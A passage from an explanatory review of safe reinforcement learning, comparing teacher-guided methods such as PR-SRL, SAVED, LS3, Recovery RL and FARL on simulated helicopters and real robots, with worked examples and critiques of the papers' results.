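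At each step, the learner follows the old policy with probability ψ. Otherwise it follows the new policy with epsilon-greedy exploration, so a random action has probability (1 − ψ)ε. After each step, the learner multiplies ψ by a number slightly below 1. If ψ starts at 1 and the multiplier is 0.95, the old policy acts about half the time after 14 steps and less than 5% of the time after 60. ψ returns to its original value at the start of the next episode.

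Matthew Taylor, Halit Bener Suay and Sonia Chernova used policy reuse in 2011 to bring human demonstrations into reinforcement learning. García and Fernández object that this method ignores how confident the teacher or the learner is. A fixed schedule also makes little sense for a helicopter, because a gust can come at step 50 or step 5,000. PR-SRL therefore sets ψ to the risk of the current state. The teacher replaces the old policy, and the case base replaces the new one. The agent explores with Gaussian noise instead of epsilon-greedy because its actions are continuous.

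### Turning distance into a probability

PI-SRL's risk function jumps from 0 to 1 at the density threshold θ, whereas PR-SRL needs one that rises gradually. García and Fernández use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 0 to near 1. If d is the distance to the nearest case, the basic version is

ϱ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k/θ)(d − θ)))

The parameter k sets how steep the curve is, and a very large k gives almost the same result as the binary rule. At d = θ the risk is 0.5, so an agent that has just crossed into an unknown state would still explore on its own nearly half the time. To make this rarer, García and Fernández move the curve to the left by θ/k:

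ϱ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k/θ)(d − θ + θ/k)))

The midpoint of the curve, where the risk is 0.5, is now at a distance of θ − θ/k, which is 0.25 for θ = 0.3 and k = 6.

The formula in the authors' manuscript has the opposite sign, which puts the midpoint at θ + θ/k, or 0.35. This is almost certainly a mistake, although it appears in both the definition and the algorithm. García and Fernández describe the shift as a move to the left, and the agent's behaviour in their experiments changed as it would with a left shift. If someone programs the method from the formula as printed, the teacher will act 27% of the time at a distance of 0.3, instead of 73%.

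With the left shift and θ at 0.3, the teacher acts with these probabilities:

| Distance to nearest case | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 27% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose the helicopter drifts 0.05 further from its nearest case at every step. PI-SRL's agent would fly all six steps to a distance of 0.3 without help. With k at 6, PR-SRL's teacher has a 40% chance of acting at least once by the time the distance reaches 0.2, and a 92% chance by 0.3. One action from the teacher may not turn the helicopter round, but the teacher flies more of the steps as the drift grows.

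When k is 1, the midpoint is at a distance of 0, so the teacher acts half the time even when the current state is identical to a stored one. This leaves the agent few chances to improve on the teacher.

A lower k gives the teacher more of the flying when the agent is within a distance of 0.3 from its cases, but less beyond that. At 0.4, the agent explores on its own 21% of the time with k at 1 but only 5% with k at 6. García and Fernández are therefore only half right to treat a low k as the cautious setting. A low k can still be safer overall, presumably because an agent that leaves most of the flying to its teacher seldom gets farther than 0.3 from its cases.

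### Starting with an empty case base

PR-SRL also drops PI-SRL's copying step. The agent begins with no cases, so every state has the maximum risk and the teacher flies the whole first episode. The agent adds cases only at the end of an episode, so it can have 6,000 when the second one starts. As the case base grows, the agent flies more of each episode itself.

Storing everything from the teacher's flights had earlier produced a policy that kept crashing, but that policy had to fly without the teacher's help. PR-SRL's agent can call the teacher when it reaches a situation unlike its stored cases, so gaps in the case base do less harm.

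García and Fernández give three main reasons for the change. PR-SRL is meant to improve on the teacher, so it doesn't need to copy the teacher well first. Starting with an empty case base should also make early learning safer, because the agent calls the teacher more often. And an agent that begins by imitating may carry a bias into its later learning. To test the effect separately, they ran PI-SRL's second step from an empty case base. This version earned lower rewards at first, because the teacher did most of the flying, but its rewards later caught up with ordinary PI-SRL's. The two versions had a similar number of failures.

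That result shows that the copying step is unnecessary for an agent that will keep exploring with a teacher available. It doesn't support the claim that learning starts more safely this way, since the failures hardly changed. The copying step is still useful to a designer who wants only a reliable copy of the teacher.

In PR-SRL, whenever the teacher acts, the agent treats the state as unknown and lists it as a new case, even if it is very close to an existing one. With k at 1, the teacher flies at least half of each episode on average, so an accepted flight adds 3,000 cases or more. The helicopter's case base would reach its limit of 49,735 within 17 such flights. A new case with the teacher's mediocre action can also be very close to one that the agent has already improved, and the agent will then use the worse action in nearby states. This may partly explain why a low k reduces the reward.

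The rest of the algorithm is the same as PI-SRL's second step. The agent learns only from episodes within 5% of the best one, and it replaces an action after a single positive error, so a lucky outcome can still mislead it.

### Flights and companies without failures

García and Fernández tested PR-SRL on the helicopter and the business simulator with k set to 1, 3, 6 and 12. They kept σ at PI-SRL's best-scoring settings, which had caused some failures. They give σ for the business simulator as 0.9 in one place and 90 in another, but only 90 matches PI-SRL's best setting. They averaged the results over ten runs, each with 5,000 flights or 100 business games.

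With the shifted curve, the agent had no failures in either task when k was 1, 3 or 6. Failures appeared at k = 12. The agent earned a good deal less reward at the lowest values of k, but at k = 6 it earned about as much as PI-SRL. This is an advance, because PI-SRL could avoid crashes only with a smaller σ, and it then lost more than twice as many points per flight.

The evidence of safety is much stronger for the helicopter than for the company. If the average crash rate had been above about 1 in 17,000 flights, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would have been over 95%. For 1,000 business games, the corresponding failure rate is about 1 in 330. Both figures apply only to the simulator and the teacher in the experiment. The method can't guarantee zero failures. Once the agent has some cases, the risk never quite reaches 1, so the agent may explore in an unknown state.

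García and Fernández also counted how often the teacher flew in known states and how often the agent explored in unknown ones. These are averages per flight of 6,000 steps:

| Risk function | Teacher acts in a known state | Agent explores in an unknown state |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid without shift, k = 12 | 483 | 122 |
| Sigmoid with shift, k = 12 | 739 | 47 |

García and Fernández regard exploration in unknown states as the really risky behaviour, and they credit the shift with preventing crashes by making it rarer. That can't be the whole explanation, because PI-SRL never explores in an unknown state, yet it crashed more often than the unshifted version of PR-SRL with k set to 6, which sometimes does. The main benefit probably comes from having the teacher act in known states, where it can correct a drift before the helicopter is in trouble.

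The extra safety requires more work from the teacher. Under the binary rule, the teacher flew about 667 steps per flight, or 11% of the total. With the unshifted sigmoid and k at 12, it flew about 1,078 steps, or 18%.

### Choosing k without causing a crash

The designer now has to choose both σ and k. García and Fernández recommend starting with σ at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and k at 1, then raising k in stages to 12. If the policy is still poor, the designer multiplies σ by ten, returns k to 1 and repeats the stages. This is gentler than raising σ alone, because σ rises only when the teacher is doing at least half the flying.

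It is also slow. With four values of k, it takes 19 runs to get from the starting point to the successful helicopter setting of σ = 0.009 and k = 6, or 95,000 flights at 5,000 per run.

The designer also has to know when to stop increasing k. García and Fernández point out that there is no need to try k = 12 once k = 6 performs well, but they could tell that it performed well because they already knew PI-SRL's best reward. Without such a benchmark on a new task, a designer may be tempted to increase k once more, and in both of these tasks the next increase caused failures.

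As future work, García and Fernández suggest letting σ change during learning, with more noise when the agent is far from unknown states and less when it is near them. The agent could set σ using the distances it already calculates, and would then not rely on the teacher alone to limit the danger.

### When the teacher crashes too

All of this depends on a safe teacher. García and Fernández also tested PR-SRL, with k = 6, using the same two unsafe helicopter teachers they had used with PI-SRL. Like PI-SRL, it learned a near-optimal policy from the teacher that crashed occasionally and did much worse with the one that crashed constantly.

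PR-SRL had crashes with both teachers, but far fewer than PI-SRL and fewer than the teachers themselves. Most of its crashes came early, as we would expect, since the teacher does most of the flying at first and the agent can't be safer than the teacher while the teacher is in control. The agent may have done better later because the rule against learning from poor episodes excluded most of the flights that crashed.

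An unsafe teacher is a particular problem for PR-SRL because the agent hands over control in unfamiliar states, whether or not the teacher can handle them. Advice that is safer than a random action can prevent some crashes, but avoiding all of them requires a teacher who can recover from those states.

### A humanoid robot that learns to walk faster

García and Fernández left trials outside a simulator for later work. In *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Shafie (2020) ran PR-SRL on a real NAO, a small humanoid robot common in research laboratories.

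A walking controller has many settings, such as step size and speed. Finding a combination that lets the robot walk isn't very hard, but tuning the settings to make it walk faster is risky because a bad combination can make the robot fall and damage itself. García and Shafie used a safe, preset walk as the teacher. The agent stored what it learned as cases and tried to increase the distance the robot travelled, while still using the preset walk with some probability.

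García and Shafie report that the robot learned much faster and fell less often during learning with PR-SRL than with other state-of-the-art algorithms. Their list of highlights makes the stronger claim that PR-SRL avoids falls. The more modest claim is more reliable, because "fewer falls" implies that the robot still fell sometimes. The study therefore supports using PR-SRL on a real machine, but it doesn't repeat the failure-free result from the simulators.

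A safe walk may not be a good way to recover from a stumble. A robot that is already toppling forwards may need a special movement, and the preset walk may not include one. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a four-legged robot with a separate recovery policy that takes over when the robot is near an unsafe state. The aim is that the robot never falls, however bad the learner's own policy is.

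*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports the number of falls in three tasks. The robot didn't fall during 45 minutes of learning to trot with less energy or 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet closer together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. Balancing on two legs keeps the robot constantly close to falling, so even a purpose-built recovery policy has little margin for preventing a fall. García and Fernández had seen the same pattern in pole-balancing, where failures were more common while the known states bordered on the error states.

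### Advice on a budget

PR-SRL's teacher answers as often as the agent asks. PI-SRL's helicopter agent, which asks less often, would still call its teacher about 3.3 million times in 5,000 flights. Other researchers have studied what to do when the teacher can give only a little advice.

Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor proposed in 2012 that a teacher should be more likely to give advice in states where it is much more confident than the learner. PR-SRL uses only the learner's side of this comparison. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, then gave the teacher a fixed number of chances to advise and compared four ways of spending them:

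- Early advising uses up the advice in the first states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters most.
- Mistake correcting requires the student to announce each action, and the teacher objects only to wrong actions in important states.
- Predictive advising does the same without announcements, because the teacher learns to predict what the student will do.

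The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions available in it:

I(s) = max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·)

Suppose Pac-Man, who collects pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him, can go up, left or right. The teacher estimates that going up will earn 2,000 points, going left 1,950, and going right, towards a ghost, 1,600. The importance is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, which is 400. If all three moves were worth about 2,000, the importance would be close to 0 and the teacher would save its advice. Clouse had used the same gap to decide when a learner should ask for help, but he calculated it from the learner's own unreliable estimates, while Torrey and Taylor use the estimates of a fully trained teacher.

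In the Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. Some students had a description of the maze that limited them to about 2,600 points per game, while others had a better one that allowed about 3,800. When teacher and student used the same description, early advising helped the weaker students a lot but made no significant difference to the stronger ones. Importance advising worked slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting worked better still. For the weaker students, predictive advising worked about as well as mistake correcting, although the teacher predicted only 79% of their actions correctly.

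These comparisons slightly favour the three methods that use importance, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one, whereas early advising has no threshold to tune. The differences were smaller in a second task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In that task the teacher correctly predicted only about half of the student's actions, and predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

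The experiments measured how fast the students learned, using test games without a teacher, but not how often the ghosts caught Pac-Man during training. A small advice budget is also a poor fit for a dangerous task, because the student gets no more help once the budget runs out. An agent learning to fly a helicopter needs a teacher available for as long as it explores.

Importance could still be useful for safety because it accounts for consequences. A helicopter tilted 28 degrees may be very close to a stored case, so PR-SRL gives it a low risk, even though a good command and a bad one would have enormously different outcomes there. But calculating importance requires estimates of how bad the outcomes of bad commands would be. The helicopter's teacher is a controller that supplies only actions, not these estimates. A teacher with learned values would have to learn about crashes somewhere,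 perhaps in a simulator.

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied budgeted advice in Pac-Man and found that a teacher should not be chosen on average score alone. They recommend also considering the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. A teacher who averages 3,000 points with a standard deviation of 600 has a coefficient of 0.2, and one who averages 3,400 with a standard deviation of 1,700 has a coefficient of 0.5. For a helicopter, the designer should also count the teacher's crashes.

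A student can also learn more from each piece of advice by remembering it. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, note that in a noisy task, performing an advised action once may not be enough to learn it. Their students choose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing earlier advice. These students significantly outperformed those who could not reuse advice. PR-SRL's case base also keeps the teacher's answers, but the agent adds noise to a stored action every time it uses one. If the agent could sometimes repeat the teacher's action unchanged, it could better estimate that action's value before trying to improve it.

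## Safe sets and recovery policies learned from demonstrations

A searchable case base works well for a helicopter whose state is twelve measurements, but many newer robots use a camera and choose actions with a neural network. Raw images are hard to compare by distance and slow to search, so these robots need another way to use past experience to limit what they try.

### Demonstrations that only start the learning

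The simplest approach is to train the network on demonstrations and then let it learn by trial and error. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this for 42 Atari video games. Their algorithm, DQfD, first trains a network to estimate Q(s, a) from recordings of human players. Besides reducing the usual temporal-difference error, the training reduces this loss:

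maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the human's action, and the margin l is zero for that action and positive for all others. Suppose the human moved left, and the network assigns a value of 5 to left and 5.5 to right. With a margin of 1, the loss is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5. It falls to zero only when the value of left is at least 1 higher than the value of right, so the agent starts by copying the human.

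After that, the agent explores with the epsilon-greedy method. It keeps training on the demonstrations, but they affect only its value estimates. Nothing checks an action before the agent takes it, and the agent is as likely to take a random action in a dangerous state as in a safe one.

DQfD scored better than a similar algorithm without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Hester and colleagues hope to use such methods on real systems, where mistakes have consequences. Better early scores would help there, but they don't limit the damage a single action can do.

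*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing policy as a guide for the first part of each episode. In a task of 100 steps, the guide might act for the first 90 and the learner for the last 10. Once the pair performs well enough, the guide acts for only 80 steps, and so on until the learner acts alone. The time step and past performance determine when the guide acts, so it doesn't take over again when the learner gets into trouble.

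A good starting policy can also get worse during learning. Uchendu and colleagues continued training a partly trained policy with a new, untrained value network. The value network's poor estimates caused the policy to lose what it had learned, and its performance fell.

Some methods keep a policy close to the recorded data at first and later remove that constraint. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes a method that penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. The method drops the penalty when the robot starts to collect new data, so that the policy can change more freely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a policy has to meet the safety requirements of a live control system as soon as it collects new data, however it was trained.

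### Planning a way back to a successful state

Demonstrations can limit exploration if the agent keeps consulting them. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) limits exploration with a safe set, a region from which the agent expects it can finish the task. SAVED stores the states from successful demonstrations, and a new state is in the safe set if it is within a distance α of a stored one.

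García and Fernández define known states in the same way, with θ in place of α. But PI-SRL checks the agent's current state, while SAVED checks where a plan would leave the agent several steps later. At each time step, SAVED works as follows:

1. The agent samples many sequences of H actions.
2. It simulates each sequence several times in a model of the system, which it has learned from the demonstrations and its own experience.
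3. It discards a sequence if any simulated run ends outside the safe set, or if more than a fraction 1 − β of the runs enter a forbidden state.
4. It ranks the remaining sequences by their expected cost, samples new ones similar to the best, and repeats the test a few times.
5. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

A plan's cost is the number of steps it spends outside the goal, plus an estimate of the cost remaining after the plan ends. The designer supplies a function that checks whether a state is forbidden, for example because it lies inside an obstacle.

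Suppose a robot's successful runs passed through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a corridor, and α is 1. The robot is at 5 and plans three steps ahead. It discards a plan that goes to 6, 7 and 8, because the plan ends 3 away from the nearest stored position. It accepts a plan that goes to 6, 7 and back to 6, even though 7 is outside the safe set. The robot can therefore explore new places as long as it expects to get back to the safe set. If it completes the task by a new route, the states on that route join the safe set.

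The weak point is the model, which is least reliable in places the robot has never been. SAVED uses five networks to predict the next state, and, as in EnsembleDAgger, they tend to disagree in unfamiliar places. The simulated runs then spread out, so one is more likely to miss the safe set, which leads the agent to discard the plan. This makes the agent more cautious, but it doesn't help if all five networks make the same mistake.

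Thananjeyan and colleagues first tested SAVED on four simulated navigation tasks, three of which had obstacles. SAVED had 50 or 100 slow but successful demonstrations for each task. They repeated every experiment three times, and SAVED never entered a forbidden state. It also reached the goal more often than the reinforcement learning methods given the same feedback. Without the safe set, its success rate was much lower.

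They then had a da Vinci surgical robot learn to tie a knot faster. They optimised the path of one arm, which had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. Learning took about an hour, and over 75% of the first 50 attempts succeeded, with occasional violations of the 1 cm limit. Some violations were to be expected because β was 0.8, which allowed a plan even if up to 20% of its simulated runs broke the limit. After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 tests and took about 22 time steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations. With only 20 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

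The choice of α matters as much as García and Fernández's choice of θ. In one navigation task, the agent could barely explore when α was too small and entered unsafe regions when α was too large.

### A safe set for camera images

SAVED's distance rule works when the state is a short list of numbers. *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to images. It first trains a network to compress each image from 12,288 numbers to 32. A second network estimates the probability that a compressed state belongs to the safe set. The estimate takes the same time however many images the agent has collected.

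The researchers can't simply label every state in a failed run as unsafe. A robot may do everything right for 100 steps and fail at the end, and its early states would then count against places from which other runs succeeded. They therefore train the classifier f towards this target:

f(sₜ) = max(1 if sₜ comes from a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ_S · f(sₜ₊₁))

Suppose a state comes from a failed run, but the classifier scores the next state at 0.9. If γ_S is also 0.9, the earlier state's target is 0.81 instead of 0. The reasoning is that a state is probably safe if the agent can get from it to a safe state.

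The planner works much like SAVED's, except that another classifier, trained on examples of violations, estimates the probability that a simulated state is forbidden. The planner accepts a probability of up to 20% at each step. In a simulated task where a robot had to push three blocks without knocking any off the table, lower limits generally led to fewer violations.

The agent can also relax the safe-set rule. By default, a plan's final state needs a score of at least 0.8. If no plan qualifies, the agent multiplies this threshold by 0.8 and searches again, lowering it to 0.64, then 0.51, and so on. This keeps the robot moving but weakens the protection when the robot cannot find a way back to familiar states. For a machine that can break, it would be safer to stop or call a person then.

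The planning horizon H affects how far the agent explores. In the pushing task, an agent that planned only one step ahead learned quickly at first but then couldn't improve much, because it had to stay close to the safe set. Planning three steps ahead worked best. When H was too large, the agent strayed too far, and errors in its model made the agent unreliable.

### A second policy for dangerous moments

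A planner needs a model of how the system responds to actions. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), from the same Berkeley group, can work without one. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to avoid violations. The recovery policy takes over when a safety critic, a network that estimates the danger of an action, gives a high estimate.

The critic learns from this equation:

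Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here cₜ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over what may happen next. A violation ends the episode, so its score is 1 and later steps add nothing. In any other state, the score is the average score at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor γ_risk. Without the discount, the score would be the probability of an eventual violation, much like risk as Geibel and Wysotzki define it.

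The task policy proposes an action, and the agent carries it out if the action's score is at most a threshold ε_risk. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. In one simulated task, a robot must lift a red block from among others without toppling any of them. One version of Recovery RL used γ_risk = 0.85 and ε_risk = 0.35 for this task. Suppose the task policy proposes a quick sideways move, after which the score will be 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average is 0.55, so the move's score is 0.85 × 0.55 ≈ 0.47, which is above the threshold, and the recovery policy takes over. If a slower move always leads to a score of 0.2, its score is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 and the robot may carry it out.

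The discount determines how early the recovery policy takes over. With these settings, a certain accident six steps away scores 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38, which is above the threshold, but one seven steps away scores 0.32, which is below it. In a simulated maze, where γ_risk was 0.5 and ε_risk was 0.15, the recovery policy would take over only two steps before a certain collision, too late for a robot that needs three steps to stop.

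The two policies also need separate training records. If the task policy proposes a dangerous push and the recovery policy moves the arm away instead, the agent records the push as the action that led to the result, so the task policy learns that proposing it makes no progress on the task. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

### Learning from accidents on purpose

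Geibel and Wysotzki's learner had to crash many times before its risk estimates were useful. Recovery RL gets most of that experience in advance. In the navigation tasks, the researchers started the agent in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random movements when it was close. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, including 363 violations.

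Advance training on the recordings mattered more than what the critic and recovery policy learned later. In the block task, performance fell sharply without this training, but much less when the researchers stopped updating both networks once the agent began to explore. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good results.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations, adding one to both counts. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In the block task, the version that planned its recoveries with a learned model had both the most successes and the fewest violations. On a da Vinci robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method.

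The ratio isn't a good measure for a machine that can wreck itself. It gives nearly the same score to an agent with 900 successes and 9 violations (901/10 = 90.1) as to one with 90 successes and no violations (91/1 = 91). The researchers also tuned every method to maximise this ratio, so a designer who wanted to avoid violations above all else might choose different settings and get a different ranking.

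### When the critic misses the danger

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. If so, the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late, and the recovery failed; otherwise, the critic had not detected it. The table shows the results for two versions of the recovery policy, one that acts directly and one that plans with a learned model.

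| Task | Recovery active, direct version | Recovery active, planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Real robot seen through a camera | 0% | not tested |

In the basic block task, the critic nearly always detected danger before a violation. On the real robot, it didn't detect danger before any violation, even though its training data included 649 violations. The researchers suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor if a good recovery policy is too hard to learn. That could help in the block task, but on the real robot the critic wouldn't have triggered a call before any of these violations.

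A neural network gives a risk score for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that score may be low without evidence that the state is safe. García and Fernández's distance rule, by contrast, treats an unfamiliar state as risky by default. Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher of their scores, which helps when only one score is too low. The agent can also correct a score that is too low, but only after a violation.

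An inaccurate critic can also misdirect the recovery policy, which learns to choose actions with low scores and so may steer the robot towards a place where the score is wrongly low. The version that planned with a model did much better in the block tasks, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

As a precaution, an agent could combine the two kinds of alarm, so that the recovery policy takes over when the critic's score is high or the state is far from the training data. This would cause more false alarms. It would also require a recovery policy that works in unfamiliar states, and a policy trained on the same data as the critic may not work there.

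### Safe sets and recovery on the same tasks

Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with Recovery RL on image-based tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone, and another was the task of pushing three blocks. They also tested a learner that started from demonstrations and received a penalty for each violation. Recovery RL used the same learner with a safety critic and a recovery policy added. These are averages over all training episodes in ten runs:

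| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and penalties | 50% | 14.6% | 43% | 3.3% |
| The same with Recovery RL | 47% | 14.2% | 47% | 5.4% |
| LS3 without its safe set | 74% | 24.7% | 37% | 12.2% |
| LS3 | 87% | 10.2% | 65% | 10.7% |

The safe set more than halved LS3's violations in the reaching task and raised its success rate in both the reaching and pushing tasks. Recovery RL made little difference to the learner it was added to, and violations in the pushing task rose slightly. Its inventors were among the LS3 researchers, who tried three or four settings for it in each task, so an unfair test seems an unlikely explanation for its weak results.

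In the pushing task, however, LS3 had about twice as many violations as Recovery RL, though it got the blocks into place more often. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the less successful methods spent less time near the edge of the table, where blocks can fall off. This can't fully explain the difference, because LS3 also had more violations per success. It had about 17 per 100 successes, compared with 12 for Recovery RL and 8 for the learner with penalties alone.

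### Looking a few steps ahead

Robots now often start with a policy trained on recorded data and then improve it through practice. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts Recovery RL to this kind of training. Its method, FARL, replaces the safety critic with a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop if the task policy continues. FARL adds up the failures predicted over the next few steps, giving later ones less weight, and the recovery policy takes over if the total is too high.

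Li and colleagues also try to collect failures that resemble those the robot will have later. In simulation, they add random noise to the pre-trained policy and record what goes wrong. This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar states, because the recorded failures start from states the policy visits. But the world model and recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy changes, so the recorded failures may resemble the robot's new ones less as learning goes on.

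The researchers built a benchmark of four simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects and can push them out of reach or break them. To test the world model, they replaced it with a critic like Recovery RL's and counted the episodes with failures during a million steps of practice.

| Task | FARL | FARL with Recovery RL's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 |
| Kicking a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 |
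| Pushing a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, where a mistake may take several steps to cause a failure. The difference in the vase task is well within the variation between runs. FARL had 44% fewer failures on average than Uni-O4, which uses the same kind of training but has no protection against failure. FARL still failed hundreds or thousands of times, so it would not protect a robot that must avoid even a single accident.

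Li and colleagues also compared FARL with three established methods that build a limit on failures into the learning objective. All three started from the same pre-trained policy but ended with much lower rewards. In the first pushing task, FARL reached a reward of 4,594, while the best of the three reached 421. This supports Recovery RL's use of a separate policy for safety, although methods designed for learning from scratch may be a poor fit for a pre-trained robot.

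On a real robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73% compared with Uni-O4 over 50 practice episodes in each of three tasks. The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained about 15%, though it started lower and finished behind FARL in two of the three tasks. These results are therefore good evidence that FARL fails less often, but not that it learns faster.

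Sudden switches between policies can also disturb learning, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2026). Its method, AutoSafe, shifts gradually from pursuing the task to protecting the system as risk rises, an idea similar to PR-SRL's. Cao and colleagues report strong safety in simulations and also tested AutoSafe on a real pole-balancing cart.

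### Who supplies the failures

These methods need different kinds of examples. The figures below come from the simulated experiments:

| Method | Successful demonstrations | Examples of failure | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED | 20 to 100 | none | a function that identifies forbidden states |
| LS3 | 50 to 500 | 50 to 300 runs, some of them random | a signal when a violation happens |
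| Recovery RL | optional | 363 to 3,466 recorded violations | a signal when a violation happens |
| FARL | 20 | 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps from failed runs | 120 demonstrations of recovery |

SAVED is the only one of these methods that can learn without examples of failure, because the designer specifies which states are forbidden. Specifying them is easy for a fixed obstacle whose position is known, but much harder when the state is a camera image of a cable that may be about to snag.

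The other three need somebody to produce failures, which does little damage in a simulator or with a sturdy object. Li and colleagues guided a real robot arm into likely failures by remote control, and collecting all three kinds of demonstration took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The fragile object in one of those tasks was only assumed to be fragile, so a collision broke nothing. Collecting data this way would not be practical with a helicopter, because each example would destroy one.

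## Inferring forbidden states from demonstrations and failures

An agent that could learn what is dangerous from safe demonstrations alone would not need to collect failures. But a demonstration records only where the teacher went. A state the teacher never entered may be forbidden, useless for the task, or just one the teacher happened not to visit, and García and Fernández's distance rule classifies all three as unknown.

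The reward can help tell them apart. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter but has a lion on it, so an expert takes the upper one. The agent trains in a simulator without the lion, so it would take the lower bridge. But if it has watched the expert give up reward by taking the longer route, it can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even though it knows nothing about lions.

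Constraint inference uses the behaviour of someone who avoids forbidden states or actions to work out which ones are forbidden. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from behaviour. In constraint inference the designer supplies the reward, because it is often easy to write down what an agent should do but hard to list everything it shouldn't do on the way.

### A teacher who takes the long way round

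Suppose a robot has to cross a grid of three rows and five columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The robot loses 1 point per move. Walls separate the rows except in the first and last columns, so a robot that never doubles back can cross in 4 moves along the bottom row, 6 along the middle row or 8 along the top row. A teacher crosses three times, always along the middle row.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how likely such behaviour is with and without a constraint. They assume that the teacher usually picks routes with a high reward, but not always. The probability of a route ξ is

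P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of the route, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks routes at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best one.

With β at 1, the teacher should take the bottom row 87% of the time, the middle row 12% and the top row 2%. A constraint removes routes from Z, which makes the remaining routes more likely:

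| Forbidden squares | Probability of one trip along the middle row | Probability of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 0.16% |
| One in the top row | 11.9% | 0.17% |
| One in the bottom row | 88% | 68% |
| One in each of these rows | 100% | 100% |

The three trips are more than 400 times as likely if the bottom row contains a forbidden square, because that would explain why the teacher gave up 2 points each time. The demonstrations provide little evidence about the top row, since the teacher would rarely have gone that way anyway.

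### How to avoid forbidding everything

The last row of the table shows a problem with this method. The most likely explanation of any set of demonstrations is that everything the teacher didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this answer by adding one constraint at a time:

1. The algorithm calculates what share of the expected routes each possible constraint would rule out. A constraint may forbid a state, an action or a feature, such as a type of ground.
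2. It discards any constraint that conflicts with a demonstration.
3. It picks the constraint that rules out the largest share.
4. It checks how much closer the constraint brings the expected routes to the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is above a threshold, it adds the constraint and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

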